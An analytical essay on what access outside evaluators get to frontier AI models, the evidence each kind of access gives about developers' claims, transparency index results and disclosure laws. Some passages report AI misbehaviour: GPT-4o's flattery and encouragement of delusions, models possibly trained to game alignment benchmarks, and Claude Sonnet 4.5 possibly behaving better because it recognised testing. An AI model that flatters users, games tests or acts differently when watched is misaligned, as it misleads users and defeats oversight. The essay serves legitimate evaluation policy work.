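Outsiders can have more than a chat window and less than the full records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access for outside evaluators:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, including from versions without safety training or with filters switched off | The system prompt, the safeguards, the subjects covered in fine-tuning, and assertions about the company's own tests |
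| 2, grey-box | Also see token probabilities, change how the model picks tokens, and fine-tune it on their own data | Also how the company ran its tests and configured the product |
| 3, white-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, how the company selected it, the safety datasets and full internal test reports |

The paper's lists reflect its focus on dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Even the highest level includes neither the reward model nor labelers' comparisons. The closest items are the names of data contractors and the datasets used to train refusals. Leaving them out is reasonable for evaluating capabilities, which come mostly from pretraining, but an evaluator investigating flattery would lack the most useful evidence.

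Charnock and colleagues suggest that level 1 might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. The GPT-4o update would have qualified as minor because OpenAI expected it to be subtle, but the company later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Evaluators often get less access than these levels describe. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outsiders getting white-box access to a closed model, or of a leading company disclosing more about its training data than level 1 requires. When the evaluation group METR wanted to know whether its findings matched OpenAI's internal results, it received a statement that the two did not contradict each other. Evaluators also get little time. A European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

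### Four claims and the evidence for them

The value of each kind of access depends on what the developer claims. The table lists what each kind of evidence could establish about four common claims.

| Claim | Prompts and outputs | Open weights | A model from before safety training | Training data and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | Its failure rate on the requests tried | Also how easily someone can remove the refusals | What it would do if the safeguards failed | What training rewarded, but not what the model does |
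| Training caused the refusals | Very little | The combined effect of all later training, if the base model is open too | The effect of safety training as a whole | The effect of particular examples or rewards, if someone retrains without them |
| The model was not trained on the test | Signs of memorised questions | Stronger signs, from the probabilities of the exact wording | Whether scores jumped during later training | Copies of the questions, and rewards aimed at them |
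| The fault will not return | Whether it is back in the current version | The same, for one fixed release | Whether later training introduced it | Whether training still rewards it |

#### "The model refuses harmful requests"

Outsiders can largely test whether a model refuses harmful requests by using only prompts and outputs. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 harmful requests at random from a large collection and the model refuses every one. A model that failed 1% of the time would refuse all 300 with a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate on that collection is below 1%.

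The result does not extend to requests unlike those in the collection, and someone with bad intentions will look for such requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling can't efficiently cover everything a user might type, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks.

Grey-box access helps with rare failures. If a model complies once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,000 samples on average to see it happen, but may be able to spot the risk in the probabilities of the first few words. With the weights, an evaluator can also try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning or by altering the model's internal state. This is a realistic test for a model that anyone can download, because users can do the same.

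#### "Training caused the refusals"

A refusal can come from a filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model, a system prompt that forbids the answer, pretraining data that lacks the relevant knowledge, or labelers who rewarded refusing. The user sees much the same message in each case. Outsiders who inferred training from behaviour had already wrongly attributed text-davinci-002's habits to RLHF.

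Access to a version of the model from before safety training helps outsiders narrow down the possible explanations for its behaviour. Dillon Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argued in 2025 that companies should report test results from both before and after they apply safety measures. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of the argument, reporting only the later results can make a system look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak.

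Suppose two released models each give useful help with 2% of dangerous requests. With the safety measures removed, the first helps with 80% and the second with 3%. The published figure of 2% is the same for both, but jailbreaking the first is a greater risk because the second mostly can't help with such requests. Comparing the rates with and without the safety measures also shows that they reduced useful help with dangerous requests by 78 percentage points in the first model and 1 in the second.

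Comparing a base model with its chat version doesn't show which training measure changed the behaviour. The difference between Llama 2's base and chat models, for example, includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and PPO. Isolating the effect of the safety comparisons would require retraining the model without them, as Chehbouni and colleagues did with GPT-2.

#### "The model was not trained on the test"

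If a model has memorised a share m of a test's answers and gets a share a of the other questions right, its score is

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that would score 60% on a test with no memorised questions gets 70% if it has memorised a quarter of them. An outsider can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls to 60%, but a fall might only mean that the new questions are harder. If a model can complete a test question word for word from its first half, the question was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to complete it proves little, because training on a question can improve the model's answer without making it able to reproduce the text.

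A developer can search its training data for the test questions and publish the overlap. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index did so for its flagship model.

RLHF makes the search less conclusive, because a developer can reward a model for the kind of answer that a safety test counts as good, using prompts that resemble the test but copy none of it. A search for matching text would find nothing, although the training had aimed at the test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) raises this problem with alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Companies report the scores, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had a related concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have been partly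 due to the model recognising that it was being tested. An evaluator would need to see the training prompts and what the reward favoured, as well as a list of datasets.

#### "The fault will not return"

This claim is about future models, so no test of today's model can establish it. Outsiders can repeat the same test on every new version if they know when the version changes. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but six do not explain how they number and retire versions, and OpenAI admits that it said too little about the GPT-4o update in its release notes. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same, which removes that uncertainty for one release, but the developer may train its next model differently.

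Testing the reward model gives better evidence about flattery than any number of conversations with the chat model. An evaluator could give the reward model pairs of candid and flattering replies and see which it scores higher, as Sharma and colleagues did with the reward model for Claude 2. If it still scores the flattering replies higher, the chat model may flatter users again as soon as the developer trains it for longer or weakens whatever was limiting the flattery.

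Neither a test that finds no sycophancy nor clean training data would guarantee that a model is not sycophantic. Blank and colleagues found that comparisons without any flattery can still produce sycophancy. OpenAI had full records of the GPT-4o update and had tested its parts separately without seeing the problem. Someone with the records can run the right experiment, but they still have to think of it and pay for the training.

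### What developers publish now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged between those years, added 55 new ones, and made several of the others stricter, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less.

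The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index and scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, down from about 55, a drop of roughly 6 points rather than 17. Of those nine, IBM gained 31 points and the business-software company Writer gained 16. The other seven lost points, with OpenAI down 14 and Meta down 29.

Companies were also less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Reports that the researchers had to compile from public sources scored about half as high on average as those the companies prepared, partly because companies preparing their own often released new information.

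Specific disclosures that a company has stopped making are firmer evidence of a decline in disclosure than the averages are. Meta described Llama 2's training in detail in 2023 but published no technical report for Llama 4. According to Wan and colleagues, the things Meta no longer discloses include its instructions for creating data, its training stages and the objective of each stage.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. It gives OpenAI no points for information about the sources of its human-made data, the instructions to the people who made the data, their pay and location, the stages of training or the objective of each stage. OpenAI had published much of this for InstructGPT, though not the pay. OpenAI earned one of the 34 points available for information about how a company builds its model, for naming its web crawler and explaining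 how websites can block it.

Anthropic earned three of the 34 points for Claude 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company gets human data from internal teams and outside vendors, and its contract workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It publishes standards for their well-being but not their pay. Its early RLHF papers described the instructions given to labelers, but Anthropic got no point for them because it was unclear whether it still used the same ones.

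IBM earned all 34 points, so a company can publish this information. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask what went into a product before they build on it. IBM also said its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million in total, so a rival might gain less by copying it than by copying a leading chatbot.

The index is a limited guide to RLHF. A company gets the same credit for disclosing its instructions to labelers as for disclosing how much water training used, and there is no separate indicator for the reward model. A company could raise its score by 20 points without revealing anything about human feedback.

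### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and since August 2026 they have faced penalties for not complying. The summary can show that a developer used human feedback, but it does not include the individual comparisons. It also omits the reward model, which is a product of the data. Wan and colleagues expect the rule to improve disclosure about training data, but note that the Act requires developers to disclose little else publicly.

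Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code gives evaluators more access than the public. This access must be "appropriate", which can include training data, test sets and past results when they are relevant to a serious risk. Charnock and colleagues say that companies following the code must also let outside evaluators who monitor released models use the versions with the fewest safety measures. This would give evaluators the earlier model they need to test whether safety training caused a refusal.

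It is doubtful that the code would have helped with GPT-4o. Access depends on what the code calls systemic risks, which include loss of control and harmful manipulation. An evaluator might argue that a chatbot which encourages delusions manipulates its users, but would have to establish this before asking for the reward signals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed it when Wan and colleagues published their index, though they can comply with the Act in other ways.

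California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to publish human feedback data or reward models. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary of training datasets. Because it counts fine-tuning as training, it covers some of the data used after pretraining.

### The case for relying on tests

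Developers now report far more testing than they did in 2022. The InstructGPT paper reported labelers' preferences and a few academic tests. For o3, OpenAI published results on jailbreaks, invented facts, bias, software engineering, biology and cybersecurity. METR, Apollo Research, the security group Pattern Labs and government institutes in the US and UK tested it before release, and METR received early versions as well as the final candidates. Someone deciding whether to use o3 has much better evidence about its behaviour than InstructGPT's customers had.

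This progress is uneven. Only 4 of the 13 companies in the index tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only IBM released what others would need to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence that their safety measures worked, and none made that evidence reproducible. OpenAI writes system cards for "big new launches", a category that did not include the GPT-4o update.

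A deeper argument is that a model's behaviour matters more than how it was trained. If a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, that person is harmed whatever the reward signals were, and an unpublished training history does no damage if the model behaves well. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this view. OpenAI had all of its records and still approved the launch, but users found the fault within days without them. Varied and sceptical testing was more useful for finding the fault than knowing how the model was trained.

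But users found the flattery only after OpenAI had released the update to a service with 500 million weekly users. If testers had known that OpenAI had begun to reward thumbs-up ratings, they would have had a reason to look for flattery first, since earlier research had linked approval to agreement. Records also matter when testers have to predict behaviour in untried situations, because a thousand good answers are less reassuring if the developer trained the model on very similar questions.

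The objection that disclosure helps rivals and attackers is stronger for some records than for others. A collection of prompts that once broke a model's safeguards could help someone break them again. A competitor could train a model against a published reward model without paying for the comparisons, and an attacker might use it to find harmful answers that it fails to penalise. Publishing basic figures about labelers is much less risky.

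Companies do not always draw such distinctions. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property to explain why it withheld 27 of the 100 kinds of information in the index. Google gave more specific reasons, including the danger that someone who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them. That is a serious concern for web pages that anyone can edit, but it applies much less to comparisons that a company collected from its own labelers and has finished using.

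A developer can also show records to evaluators without publishing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and systems that let evaluators query a dataset without receiving a copy. They accept that these arrangements take staff time, that the technical tools are still cumbersome, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. An evaluator could test a reward model by submitting pairs of answers and receiving only the scores.

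Confidential access leaves the public relying on the evaluator's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that readers can form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Rival companies would benefit too, because they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which seldom give enough detail for them to copy those methods. Cotra concedes that METR does not fully meet this standard. Its report on a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

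Cotra's essay also argues that most of what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to confirm or refute, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence rather than "verifying" those claims. The same applies to claims about more ordinary faults. "We focused too much on short-term feedback" is too vague for an evaluator to test, unlike "adding this reward signal doubled the rate of flattery".

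OpenAI could make such a claim without releasing any user's ratings. It would need to train two versions of the model, identical except for the added signal, and publish how often each gave flattering answers on a public test. Outsiders would still have to trust that OpenAI had run the experiment as described, unless it let an evaluator query both versions.
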